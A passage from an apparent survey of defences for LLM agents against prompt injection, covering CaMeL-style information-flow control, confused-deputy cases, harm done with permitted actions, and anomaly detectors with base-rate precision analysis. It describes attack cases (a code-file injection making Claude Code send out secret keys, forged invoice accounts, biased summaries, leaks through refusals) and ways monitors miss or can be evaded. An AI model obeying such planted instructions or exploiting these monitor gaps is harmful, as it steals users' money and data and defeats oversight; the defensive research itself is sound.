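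Grounding is the problem of linking the words in a rule to things the monitor can recognise. "Regular" might mean every supplier in the register, or only those the firm has paid in the past year. "Sensitive" presumably includes the contracts folder, but it may or may not include a price list. The rule has no definite meaning until somebody decides what these words cover, and the request seldom specifies this.

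Checkability is the problem of telling whether a finished policy matches the request. Any automatic check has to interpret the request, so it can be wrong too. Restricting users to standard forms of request, or policies to a simple set of rules, might make the check reliable enough to be useful, but users would lose some of the convenience of talking to an agent in ordinary language.

Policy synthesis means translating a request into a policy. A dependable translator would limit how far the policy could depart from the request and would update the policy as the work changed. Existing systems usually rely on a single unchecked answer from a model, and CoDA's banking result shows the problems this can cause.

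### Eleven attacks on real agents

The same paper analyses 11 attacks on commercial products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the coding agent Devin, and classifies each attack by the principles it broke.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data reach only permitted destinations | 11 |
| Least privilege | Components have only the permissions they need | 6 |
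| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | The agent cannot alter its own controls | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | The design expects people to make mistakes | 2 |

Most of the attacks broke more than one principle, and the paper's case descriptions mention a few violations missing from these totals. Ten of the 11 attacks come from one security researcher's blog, so the counts don't measure how common each failure is.

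In one attack on Claude Code, a malicious instruction in a code file led the agent to read secret keys on the developer's computer and send them to an outside server. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could contact unknown addresses, but Anthropic had mistakenly exempted the routine network command that the attack used. The exemption gave the agent more freedom than its work required, which violated the principle of least privilege. The agent was also allowed to read the keys, and no rule stopped it from sending them out with the network command.

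The weakness all 11 cases share is that a permission controls whether the agent may open a file, but not what happens to the contents afterwards.

### How CaMeL follows the data

Information-flow control fills this gap by labelling data by source or secrecy and restricting where it may go. The best-known version for agents is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It builds on a design by Simon Willison, who in 2023 proposed dividing the agent's work between two models, so that the one with access to tools never reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL adds labels to this design. If the owner asks the office assistant to pay the invoice that arrived this morning, it works roughly as follows:

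1. A planning model reads the owner's request, but none of the mail. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. Only the interpreter can call tools, and it begins by fetching the email.
3. The interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no access to tools. This model returns two values, 1,800 dollars and an account number.
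4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Anything computed from a labelled value inherits the label, so both values now carry the mark of an outside email.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter gives a policy function the tool call, the values in it and their labels. The function allows or denies the call.

The planted instruction to share the contracts folder fails because the program has no such step, and the quarantined model cannot add one. Separating the two models does not stop the false account number, because it is only a value in a legitimate step. The separation protects the control flow (which steps run and in what order), but the labels and the policy are needed to protect the data flow (which values go into those steps).

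*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) provides some evidence on how much each part contributes, using AgentDojo's banking tasks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Planning before reading should defeat these attacks without any labels. In one exception, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained. With policy checks off, an attacker could then control the agent through the file.

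### The cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with and without its policy checks, and Zhou and colleagues did the same on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of all 97 AgentDojo tasks. The table shows the tasks CaMeL completed when not under attack.

| Test | Model | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
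| Banking, Garby and colleagues | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Slack, Zhou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 of 21 (71%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Slack, Zhou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 (76%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Slack, Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 17 of 21 (81%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Slack, Zhou and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 21 (62%) | 4 of 21 (19%) |
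| All tasks, *SecureClaw* | Not compared | Not compared | 29 of 97 (30%) |

In the *SecureClaw* run, none of 629 attacks succeeded. However, CaMeL greatly reduced the number of tasks completed, and newer models did not lessen that loss. The samples are small, and all three teams were presenting alternatives to CaMeL, so they had no particular reason to optimise its performance. But a fourth team, which was testing attacks, found a similar loss. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, CaMeL's strictest mode completed 36.5% of tasks, compared with 86.5% for an undefended agent.

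One of the example rules in *CaMeLoT* forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. This rule would prevent the theft of the 1,800 dollars through the planted invoice. It would also stop the firm from paying any invoice that arrives by email, including legitimate ones, because the amount always comes from outside the firm.

Planning in advance also has drawbacks. The plan must cover everything the agent might find, which is much harder for operating a computer screen than for reading an invoice. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to computer use and found that an average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The extra model calls also slow the agent down (*ToolFence*, 2026). CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so it may refuse a call after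 much of the work is done. Nikolaou and colleagues address this last problem by checking the whole plan before it starts and returning it to the planning model for repair if any path through it would break a rule. Their method is cautious and may reject some safe plans.

In the Slack tests, every model resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's standard attacks even with the policy checks off, so those attacks could not show whether the checks help. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a stronger attacker by forcing the part of the agent that read the malicious text to obey it. This test is more relevant to a firm that expects its model to be fooled occasionally. They ran it on their own system, ELBA, in which the agent writes programs and software rejects any that could break the policy. Without policies, 15.5–42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 attacks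 on each model succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

### Spreading labels and controlled exceptions

Labels tend to spread. When a model reads text from several sources, nobody can yet say which source influenced which part of its answer, so a careful system gives the answer the labels of everything the model read:

labels(output) = labels(input 1) ∪ labels(input 2) ∪ … ∪ labels(input n)

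If the office assistant summarises 40 emails and one is from a stranger, the whole summary becomes untrusted, as does any report that draws on it and any payment schedule that draws on the report. Eventually almost everything carries every label, and the monitor must either block most of the firm's work or ignore the labels.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests some ways to make labels more precise. Researchers could measure how much an input influenced the answer, for example by removing it and seeing what changes, or trace its influence inside the model. These are research proposals that a firm could not rely on today.

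In the meantime, systems need controlled exceptions. Endorsement lets a policy treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. The firm might endorse the amount on an invoice if it matches a purchase order, but still require the account to come from the register. Declassification lets a policy release a particular piece of confidential data for a stated purpose, as when the owner approves sending one contract to the solicitor.

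Garby and colleagues tested endorsement in an agent called Randori, which writes its exceptions into the plan before it reads any outside data. With Qwen3.7-plus as the model, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with endorsement and 30 without it. With MiMo-v2.5, the figures were 31 and 26. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement this attack fails, but so does the same task with an unaltered file. The experiment covered only one part of AgentDojo and did not use attacks tailored to Randori, so the low rate may not hold against an adaptive attacker who looks for plans with broad exceptions.

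The firm could instead ask a person to approve each exception, but this works only if the person can see what is really happening. In the data-injection study, three coding agents asked for approval before running a malicious command, but the on-screen explanation repeated the forged claim that one of the project's maintainers had recommended it. A reasonable user would probably have agreed. Frequent requests for approval also encourage people to approve them without reading.

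### Leaks in the monitor and through refusals

An information-flow system depends on tracking labels correctly, and a small omission can make it ineffective. When the data-injection team tested CaMeL in its normal mode, 23.1% of their attacks succeeded, almost as many as the 25.0% that succeeded with no policies. Because of a bug, values that the quarantined model extracted lost the labels of the text they came from, so the policy treated them as trusted. In strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data influence the choice of steps, none of the attacks succeeded.

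Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL that are more theoretical. For example, CaMeL updates a value's label when the program changes the value, but secret data can also influence a value by causing the program to leave it unchanged. An outsider would first have to influence the plan to exploit this, which CaMeL is designed to prevent, so this is more a flaw in CaMeL's guarantee than a ready-made attack. To rule out such flaws, Garby and colleagues built Randori on a small programming language and gave a computer-checked proof that secret data cannot affect public results in any program written in it. The proof leaves some exceptions. For instance, whether a program finishes can still reveal a little about the secret.

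Refusals can leak information in the same way. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary loop that tries again after a failure, and the loop does not track labels. If a policy refuses a call only when a secret has a certain property, the refusal reveals one yes-or-no fact about the secret. One such fact is seldom useful alone, but a series of them can identify the secret. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so 20 answers that each halve the possibilities are enough to identify it, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

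A refusal can also give an attacker information. Suppose an injected instruction tells the office assistant to open a file about planned redundancies. The monitor denies permission, so the assistant never reads the file. But the reply "permission denied", unlike "file not found", reveals that the file exists, and the assistant can pass this on in a later email. Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that ordinary label tracking misses this leak because no data came out of the file to be labelled.

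Chinaei proposes a monitor that records each refusal and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. The monitor can block that call if it would send data outside the system. In three hand-built test scenarios, one of them a leak through a refusal, the monitor stopped attacks that simpler label tracking missed, and each check took less than a millisecond. Three scenarios are thin evidence, and they do not show how often the monitor would block an honest email sent after a refusal. An attacker might also evade the monitor by waiting for one more tool call. A simpler precaution is to give the same bare answer to every refused or failed request. This reveals less to the attacker but makes it harder for the assistant to correct an honest mistake.

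Even a monitor without these leaks would enforce only the policy it is given. Dehghantanha notes that CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy and the policy is correct, and that several individually permitted flows may combine into one that nobody intended.

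## Harm done with permitted actions

An attacker can succeed even when the policy is correct and the monitor checks every tool call. Suppose the firm with the office assistant has a new supplier, and the owner asks the assistant to pay the supplier's first invoice. The firm has no bank account on record for the supplier, so the policy for this task lets the assistant use the account printed on the invoice. But before the invoice went out, a thief broke into the supplier's mailbox and changed the account number. The assistant pays 1,800 dollars to the thief without breaking any rule.

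### Telling it apart from a faulty policy

Harm is done within permission when the policy allows an action, the user's task needs that permission, and the result serves the attacker. The second condition excludes mistakes in the policy. The policy is at fault if someone could stop the attack by tightening the rules, without blocking the task or giving the monitor new information.

| Case | Example with the office assistant | Remedy |
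|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | The assistant pays the same invoice twice because no rule limits repeat payments | Write the rule |
| Over-broad rule | The assistant may share files with any outside address, though the task involves only the solicitor | Narrow the rule |
| Bypassed check | The assistant pays through the bank's website, where no monitor runs | Put a check on that path |
| Harm within permission | The assistant pays a new supplier's invoice into the account that a thief has put on it | Get more information, or ask a person |

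A separate check on the finished task may reveal that a rule is missing, as *Agenra* (2026) points out.

Harm caused by overly broad rules is easy to mistake for harm done with properly permitted actions. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a program that turns a written policy into fixed checks on tool calls. Its rules for a banking agent allowed payments to anyone the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. In one test, the user only asked a question, but planted instructions led the agent to make four payments of $10,000 to payees in the history. The rules allowed these payments, although the task required none. Yu and colleagues suggest tying each payment to a request for that payment, but they have not yet tested this.

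### The confused deputy

The idea that a program can do harm with authority it properly holds goes back to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated code into a form the computer could run, kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

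Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but found no check that worked. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, some might have legitimate access to the compiler's own directory, and that directory held sensitive files besides the billing file. The compiler drew authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises the holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without permission to write to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

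*LLM agents security duality* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which act with the user's privileges while reading text that other people wrote. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks. It also related this definition to information-flow integrity, the property that untrusted data do not influence sensitive actions. CaMeL's labels help to protect this property.

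The new supplier's invoice is harder to defend against than Hardy's case. The compiler needed its permission to write the statistics and misused it to write the debugging output, so separating the two jobs solved the problem. The office assistant, however, uses its permission for the job the owner intended. Even if the owner gave it a capability to pay only the account on this invoice, the money would still go to the thief.

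### Counting what a hijacked agent can still do

Most security tests plant an injection and see whether the agent obeys it, so the results depend on both the model's resistance and the policy's strength. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the policy alone. They assumed that an attacker had fully hijacked the agent, then checked whether any sequence of tool calls the policy allows would achieve the attacker's goal.

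They compared an agent with no policy, an agent with an allowlist of tools for each task, and an agent under Sapien, their own system. In Sapien, a model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything else. The rules can depend on earlier steps. If a user asks for a refund to "the person who sent me money last week", an allowlist can only switch the payment tool on, for any recipient and any amount. A Sapien policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then to pay only a sender and an amount from that list. Where ordinary code cannot check something, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy can ask another model a yes-or-no question.

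Tiffany and colleagues made the pessimistic assumption that the attacker could get a "yes" to every such question. If the attacker's text could influence rules that Sapien writes partway through a task, they also assumed that every tool call at that point was allowed. They counted an attack as blocked if the policy forbade a tool it needed, and as successful if the policy allowed the benchmark's own attack sequence or if a model playing the attacker found another sequence that worked. They judged the remaining cases by hand.

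| Test | Attacks | Blocked with no policy | Blocked by allowlist | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 0% | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The zeros follow from the assumption that the agent does whatever the attacker wants. The gap between the two benchmarks is more interesting. Toolathlon has longer tasks in realistic software. It came with no attacks, so the team wrote some that use the tools each task already needs. In one, the agent compiles interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to change a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. An allowlist cannot stop this because the task requires the agent to write that file.

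On AgentDojo, the agent with Sapien's rules completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than the agent with no policy. This was a much smaller loss than CaMeL's, but writing each policy took 43–100 seconds on average.

Most of the attacks that got through were what the team calls semantic, meaning that telling the harmful action from the legitimate one requires understanding a text, which no fixed check can do. These made up 82.1% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. Another 16.1% on AgentDojo succeeded because the agent's reading was unrestricted, which is enough for an attacker who only wants it to visit a certain web address. The rest, 1.8% on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon, came from imprecise policies, where Sapien could have written a tighter rule. A typical imprecise policy on Toolathlon limited the agent to the right folder but not to the right file.

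A single attacker goal accounts for 36% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo. It only asks the agent to output a certain sentence, which involves no tool call, so no monitor of tool calls could block it. Without that goal, semantic attacks would still make up about 72% of the successes.

On the full Toolathlon run, 75 of the 212 attacks got through. If the 16% share holds for that run, about 12 of them came from imprecise policies, and perfect policies would have raised the blocked share only from 64.6% to about 70%. The count covers attacks that a policy leaves possible, so it doesn't predict how often they would happen. A real attacker would still have to hijack the model, and the yes-or-no checks would presumably stop some attempts.

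### "Follow the instructions in this file"

Users sometimes ask an agent to follow instructions in a document. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that tells the reader to send a completed report to an address listed below. Sending the report is part of the task if the user told the agent to do whatever the document says, but an agent that sends it when asked for a summary has followed an injected instruction.

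Three of the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to read a file and act on it. In one, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in "bill-december-2023.txt", and the account number appears only in that file. Yu and colleagues found that Progent, which writes its rules from the user's request, sometimes allowed payments to the attacker's account because the request doesn't name an account. Their own system blocked every payment to the attacker, but it also blocked payment of the genuine bill.

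FIDES, an information-flow system introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also fails to complete the task because it blocks most banking actions once the agent has read the file, as its designers intended. CaMeL's developers recorded a successful attack of this kind but did not count it among the threats they meant to stop. Randori can make exceptions for untrusted data, so it completes some of these tasks, but its only two failures under attack both occurred on one of them.

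Garby and colleagues compared the attacks that four systems failed to stop: CaMeL, FIDES, Randori and TACIT. These attacks were payments directed by a document and cases where the agent repeats an attacker's text, such as a planted hotel review. The researchers take the agreement between independent systems as evidence of a limit on all information-flow defences. The way labels work supports this conclusion for the payments, because a label records where an instruction came from and so cannot distinguish an honest instruction from a malicious one in the same document. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four teams used AgentDojo and so tested on the same few tasks.

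The problem also arises outside banking. Coding agents routinely set up software by following a project's documentation, which their designers mean them to trust. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) tested attacks planted in such documentation. The attacks had high success rates in most conditions, although each condition had only seven trials.

### A security failure, or the delegation the user asked for?

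*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats some of these cases as outside the aims of a defence. The defence it describes reruns each step with outside text rewritten to inform the agent without directing it, and blocks any tool call that does not recur. This comparison helps little when the user wants the text to direct the agent, because legitimate calls would disappear too.

They therefore exclude "pure explicit delegation", in which the user explicitly lets text that an attacker can modify fully determine an action or a critical detail, and that action or detail is itself the attacker's goal. Their example is completing a to-do list from a file that the attacker can edit. Excluding these cases and attacks that only alter text removed 62 of 944 AgentDojo test cases.

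AttriGuard aims to cover partial delegation, such as when a user asks the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it is not. The page's language may determine which of them gets the email, but any text on the page that makes the agent email Carol is an attack. An attacker who only wants Bob to receive the email can write the page in French, and the user's request does not rule this out.

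This can reasonably be called delegation. Tiffany and colleagues argue that a user who hands over a to-do list has in effect typed its contents into the request. An attacker who can edit the list can add a task without deceiving the model. The agent then does what the user asked, and the fault lies with whoever let a stranger edit the file.

But users seldom mean to delegate that much. Someone who says "pay the bill in this file" probably expects a bill of roughly the usual size from a company they know, and may have no idea who else can edit the file. A human bookkeeper would question a bill for ten times the normal amount, even though the request set no limit.

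The exclusion is reasonable for a research test, because a method that has only the request and the file cannot reliably tell an honest instruction from a malicious one. But it makes the result a poor guide to a firm's risk. A success rate of zero that leaves out delegated documents does not measure the risk from them, and the firm loses the same money however researchers classify the loss. The sensible course is to treat permission to edit such a file as permission to give the assistant orders, and to restrict it accordingly.

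A firm can also delegate less. FIDES allows a model without tools to read the untrusted text and return only "yes" or "no", or one option from a fixed list. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. If the model reading a bill can only select one of the 32 suppliers in the firm's register, its answer carries at most 5 bits, far too few to hold an account number. The attacker could still make the assistant pay the wrong supplier, and some attacks need only a "yes". The AgentDojo tests of FIDES did not include this feature, so its practical value is uncertain.

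### Three variants on the office assistant

Whether a rule can stop a permitted harm depends on what the monitor knows. Three variants of the invoice attack need quite different information.

To catch a false bank account on a real invoice, the monitor needs the supplier's true account from a source the thief does not control. Staff could phone the supplier on the number in the signed contract, not the one on the invoice, and enter the confirmed account in the register. The monitor will then block the payment because the thief's account does not match. The call causes a delay whenever the firm takes on a supplier or a supplier changes banks. Without it, the firm either pays whatever account the invoice gives or refuses genuine bills.

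**A biased summary.** The owner asks the assistant to summarise three quotes for a cleaning contract. One bidder has planted text that makes the assistant omit that bidder's cancellation fee, and the owner signs. The assistant has only read files and written an answer, so there is no suspicious tool call to block. Chang and colleagues describe a similar attack in which a summary gives an invoice total as $50 instead of $500.

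A rule can decide part of this if the firm lists what every summary must contain, such as the price, start date and cancellation fee, and has bidders enter those values in a form. Ordinary software can then compare the summary with the form. The software cannot judge whether the summary is fair, because a bidder can also gain from flattering wording or from a drawback left to the last line. That judgement requires someone who has read the quotes. A second model could do it, as in Sapien, but it would also read the attacker's text and could be fooled by it. However, the second model could only withhold permission, so fooling it would not let the attacker do anything the other rules forbid.

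An agent can do harm by making a correct payment too early. For example, a supplier in financial trouble sends an invoice with the right account and the agreed amount. Under the contract, the firm pays 30 days after delivery, but the assistant follows planted text and pays at once, and the goods never arrive. A policy that checks only the recipient and the amount will approve the payment. Sapien's policies control which calls an agent may make and in what order, but not when.

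This variant is the easiest to turn into a rule, since the monitor needs only the payment terms from the signed contract and a delivery record from the firm's own staff. With these, it can refuse any payment before delivery or well before the contract's due date. It can't rely on the due date on the invoice, because the attacker wrote it. If the harm is that early payment would leave too little money for wages, the monitor also needs the bank balance and a list of payments the firm has already promised.

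### What access control has to keep pace with

A learned filter has to keep up with new wordings of an attack, but a rule about bank accounts doesn't have to change when the attack is reworded. Yu and colleagues found that three questions covered the nine attacker goals in AgentDojo's banking tests: whether the user or the transaction history supplied the recipient, whether the user supplied the password, and whether the user had asked for a change at all. Seven of the nine goals depended on the recipient. The number of rules therefore grows with the kinds of harmful action, not with the number of ways to word an attack.

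That person instead has to keep up with changes at the firm, adding a rule before the assistant can safely use a new tool and a register entry for each new supplier. Hardy saw how this can go wrong at Tymshare, where each clause that allowed something new made secure programs insecure and each restriction broke programs that people relied on. The conditions for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Keeping the firm's records accurate may help more than adding exceptions, because a simple rule that uses a reliable register can decide cases that even a complicated rule can't decide without one.

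Better rules will also change what attackers try. If an assistant cannot pay an unknown account, an adaptive attacker has more reason to distort a summary or edit a file that the assistant takes instructions from. Tests may be slow to show this shift. Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks and found that most contain relatively few attacks that stay on the user's topic and change only the content. A defence could score close to 100% on such a benchmark while real attackers moved to harms the benchmark does not cover.

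Access control can keep up with attackers when the firm can state what makes an action harmful and get the facts from a source the attacker does not control. More rules will not prevent the harm when it depends on what a text means. In those cases, the firm can have a person read the source text, keep the task away from the assistant, or allow the action and monitor for permitted but unusual behaviour.

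## Anomaly baselines: spotting a hijacked agent by its behaviour

An anomaly baseline is a model of an agent's normal behaviour. Software can compare each session with the baseline and alert staff to departures from it. Suppose the policy lets the office assistant share folders because some of its tasks require it. The assistant processes 400 invoices without sharing anything, then opens invoice 401 and shares the contracts folder. This is allowed, but anyone who knew the assistant's usual work would want to look into it.

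Anomaly detection is much older than AI agents. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces it to a 1980 report by James Anderson, who suggested searching computer logs for activity at odd hours or in odd amounts to catch people using stolen accounts. This method doesn't require anyone to foresee the particular attack. But unusual behaviour is only grounds for suspicion, and users often have good reasons to ask for something unusual.

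### From a recorded trace to an alert

A trace is the record of one session. It lists each tool call in order, along with the values the agent passed to the tool (the arguments) and what the tool returned. A gateway, a program that relays calls between the agent and its tools, can record all of this without access to the model.

Software then reduces each trace to features that it can compare. For an invoice session, these might be the tools the assistant used, their order, the recipient and amount of the payment, the number of calls and the length of the results. The software uses these features to calculate a score, which increases the more the session looks like an attack or differs from normal work. If the score reaches a threshold, staff get an alert. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

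Some attacks barely affect the features. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested a detector that reads the text of arguments and results. In one test run, it caught 86.9% of the attacks that altered both, but only 36.8% of the 57 that altered just an argument. This matters for the firm with the new supplier, because a payment to a thief's account uses the same tools in the same order as an honest payment and differs only in the account number.

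### Four ways to judge a trace

Detectors differ mainly in where their standard of suspicious behaviour comes from.

| Approach | Source of the standard | Possible reason for an alert about the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model of normal behaviour | Past sessions that were presumably honest | It has never shared a folder while paying an invoice |
| Classifier trained on attacks | Past sessions labelled as honest or hijacked | The session resembles earlier hijackings |
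| Hand-written constraints | Somebody's judgement | It shared a folder after opening mail from a stranger |
| Second model | The user's request | The owner asked for a payment, and sharing a folder doesn't help with that |

Only the model of normal behaviour is strictly a baseline, but researchers evaluate all four in much the same way, and many detectors combine them. Like any policy, hand-written constraints depend on someone thinking of the harmful case. They can be stricter than the rules of a reference monitor, though, because a mistaken alert takes up a few minutes of someone's time but doesn't stop the work, as a mistaken refusal would.

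**TraceAegis** (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns from traces of an agent's normal behaviour. The paper's example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent always looks up symptom keywords and analyses the patient's description before it consults a department. If the patient needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, it may consult them in either order. TraceAegis works out which tools must come first and which can run in either order. It then cuts each trace into short units, such as "keywords, analysis, orthopaedics", and uses a language model to summarise the conditions under which each unit occurs. For example, knee pain and arm pain both lead to orthopaedics.

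TraceAegis checks a new trace in two steps. It first raises an alert if the trace contains a unit that has never occurred before, such as consulting a department before looking up any symptoms. If the structure is familiar, a language model then checks whether the conditions hold. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check but fails the second.

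With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis caught 289 of 300 abnormal traces from the hospital agent, and 96.7% of its alerts were correct. When Liu and colleagues left out the step that cuts traces into units, that share fell to 65.0%. They also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, where security staff attacked an agent that followed a fixed five-stage workflow. It detected 132 of the 140 sequences the staff had tampered with. A fixed workflow is a favourable case, and the figure doesn't show how many normal sessions would have set off an alert.

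**DriftNet** (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) learns from labelled attacks. It converts the text of each step into numbers that represent its meaning, and adds four checks on the arguments, such as whether an email address lies outside the user's known contacts. A small neural network uses the whole sequence of steps to classify the session as hijacked or not. It also labels each step as benign, hijacked, the point where the injection entered, or an injection that the agent resisted. Staff can use these labels to identify which message to distrust and which actions to reverse.

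The training data come from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a benchmark by the same researchers. It contains 12,536 traces, written by a language model, of agents doing email, banking, web, coding and medical work. In a full hijack, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent obeys for one or two steps and then returns to its task. In a delayed hijack, the agent works normally for a while and then takes a single harmful step. The benchmark also includes attacks that the agent resisted, and "hard negatives", which are legitimate sessions with alarming content, such as a genuine request from the company's own audit address.

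For comparison, Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a simple statistical model on six surface features, including the number of outside recipients and of suspicious keywords.

| Share of sessions flagged | Six surface features | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijacks | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijacks | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed hijacks | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Ordinary honest sessions | 9.0% | 1.5% |
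| Resisted attacks | 17.0% | 0% |
| Hard negatives | 8.3% | 2.9% |

In 98.7% of the hijacked sessions, DriftNet also identified the exact step where the injection entered. These results are strong, especially for partial and delayed hijacks, where most of the session is legitimate work.

### How rare attacks swamp the alerts

About half the traces in the TraceAegis test were abnormal, and 45% of those in the DriftNet test were hijacked. A firm would hope for a much lower rate, and the rate strongly affects how far staff can trust an alert.

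Let π be the share of sessions that attackers hijack. The true-positive rate (TPR), also known as recall, is the share of hijacked sessions that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest sessions that it flags. Out of N sessions, the detector raises N × π × TPR true alerts and N × (1 − π) × FPR false ones. Precision is the share of alerts that are true, and N cancels out:

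precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, applied this formula to several detectors. One of them combines counts of the tools an agent used with ten other features of its behaviour, such as the length of the session. On AgentDrift it has a TPR of 77.1% and an FPR of 19.2%. If attackers hijack 2% of sessions, 1,000 sessions produce roughly these results:

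| | Sessions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 20 | 15 |
| Honest | 980 | 188 |
| Total | 1,000 | 203 |

Precision is 7.6%, so staff would investigate about 12 false alerts for each true one and still miss five hijackings. If attackers hijack only one session in 1,000, precision falls to 0.4%. An assistant that runs 50 sessions a day would then trigger nearly ten alerts a day, but only one a month would be real. Staff would probably stop reading them carefully before the month ended.

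Axelsson described the same effect in ordinary computer networks. In the example, a small network produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be true. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit a detector's performance, and expected security officers who get mostly false alarms to learn to ignore every alarm.

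By the same formula, at least half the alerts are true only if the FPR is no higher than TPR × π / (1 − π). At a 2% attack rate and a TPR of 77.1%, that limit is about 1.6%, or a twelfth of the detector's actual FPR.

By this standard, TraceAegis and DriftNet are much better, but not as good as their headline figures. TraceAegis's false positive rate in the hospital test works out at about 3.3%. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would fall from 96.7% to about 37%, and DriftNet's would fall from 98.2% to about 58%. A firm could probably accept either figure if the error rates in its own traffic were similar to those in the tests.

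A detector's false positive rate depends on which honest sessions it monitors. The detector Abbasi and colleagues examined flagged 11.8% of ordinary honest sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives, which are honest sessions that resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the honest sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. An accounts department that handles urgent payment requests and changes of bank details all day may see precision closer to 3.9%.

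### Why a high AUROC hides the problem

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

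The detector with a precision of 0.076 has an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC can be high when precision is low because it does not account for how rare hijacked sessions are. An AUROC of 0.879 means that, on average, 12.1% of honest sessions score higher than a hijacked one. Staff have 980 honest sessions for every 20 hijacked ones, so if they worked through the 1,000 sessions from the highest score down, they would find about 119 honest sessions ahead of the average hijacked one.

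The attack rate doesn't enter the calculation at all, because the TPR is a share of hijacked sessions only and the FPR a share of honest sessions only. The AUROC is therefore the same whether attackers hijack half the sessions or one in a million. It also gives equal weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Abbasi and colleagues tested a small neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls, and its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.936. Yet its precision was 0.238, three times as high, because it had an FPR of 4.5% at the chosen threshold. (It also missed almost a third of the attacks.)

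Published evaluations rarely address this. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven, including those of TraceAegis, DriftNet and Zavrak's detector. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Six reported no test on data from a second benchmark or source. The eleven came from targeted searches rather than a systematic review, so the searches may have missed better evaluations.

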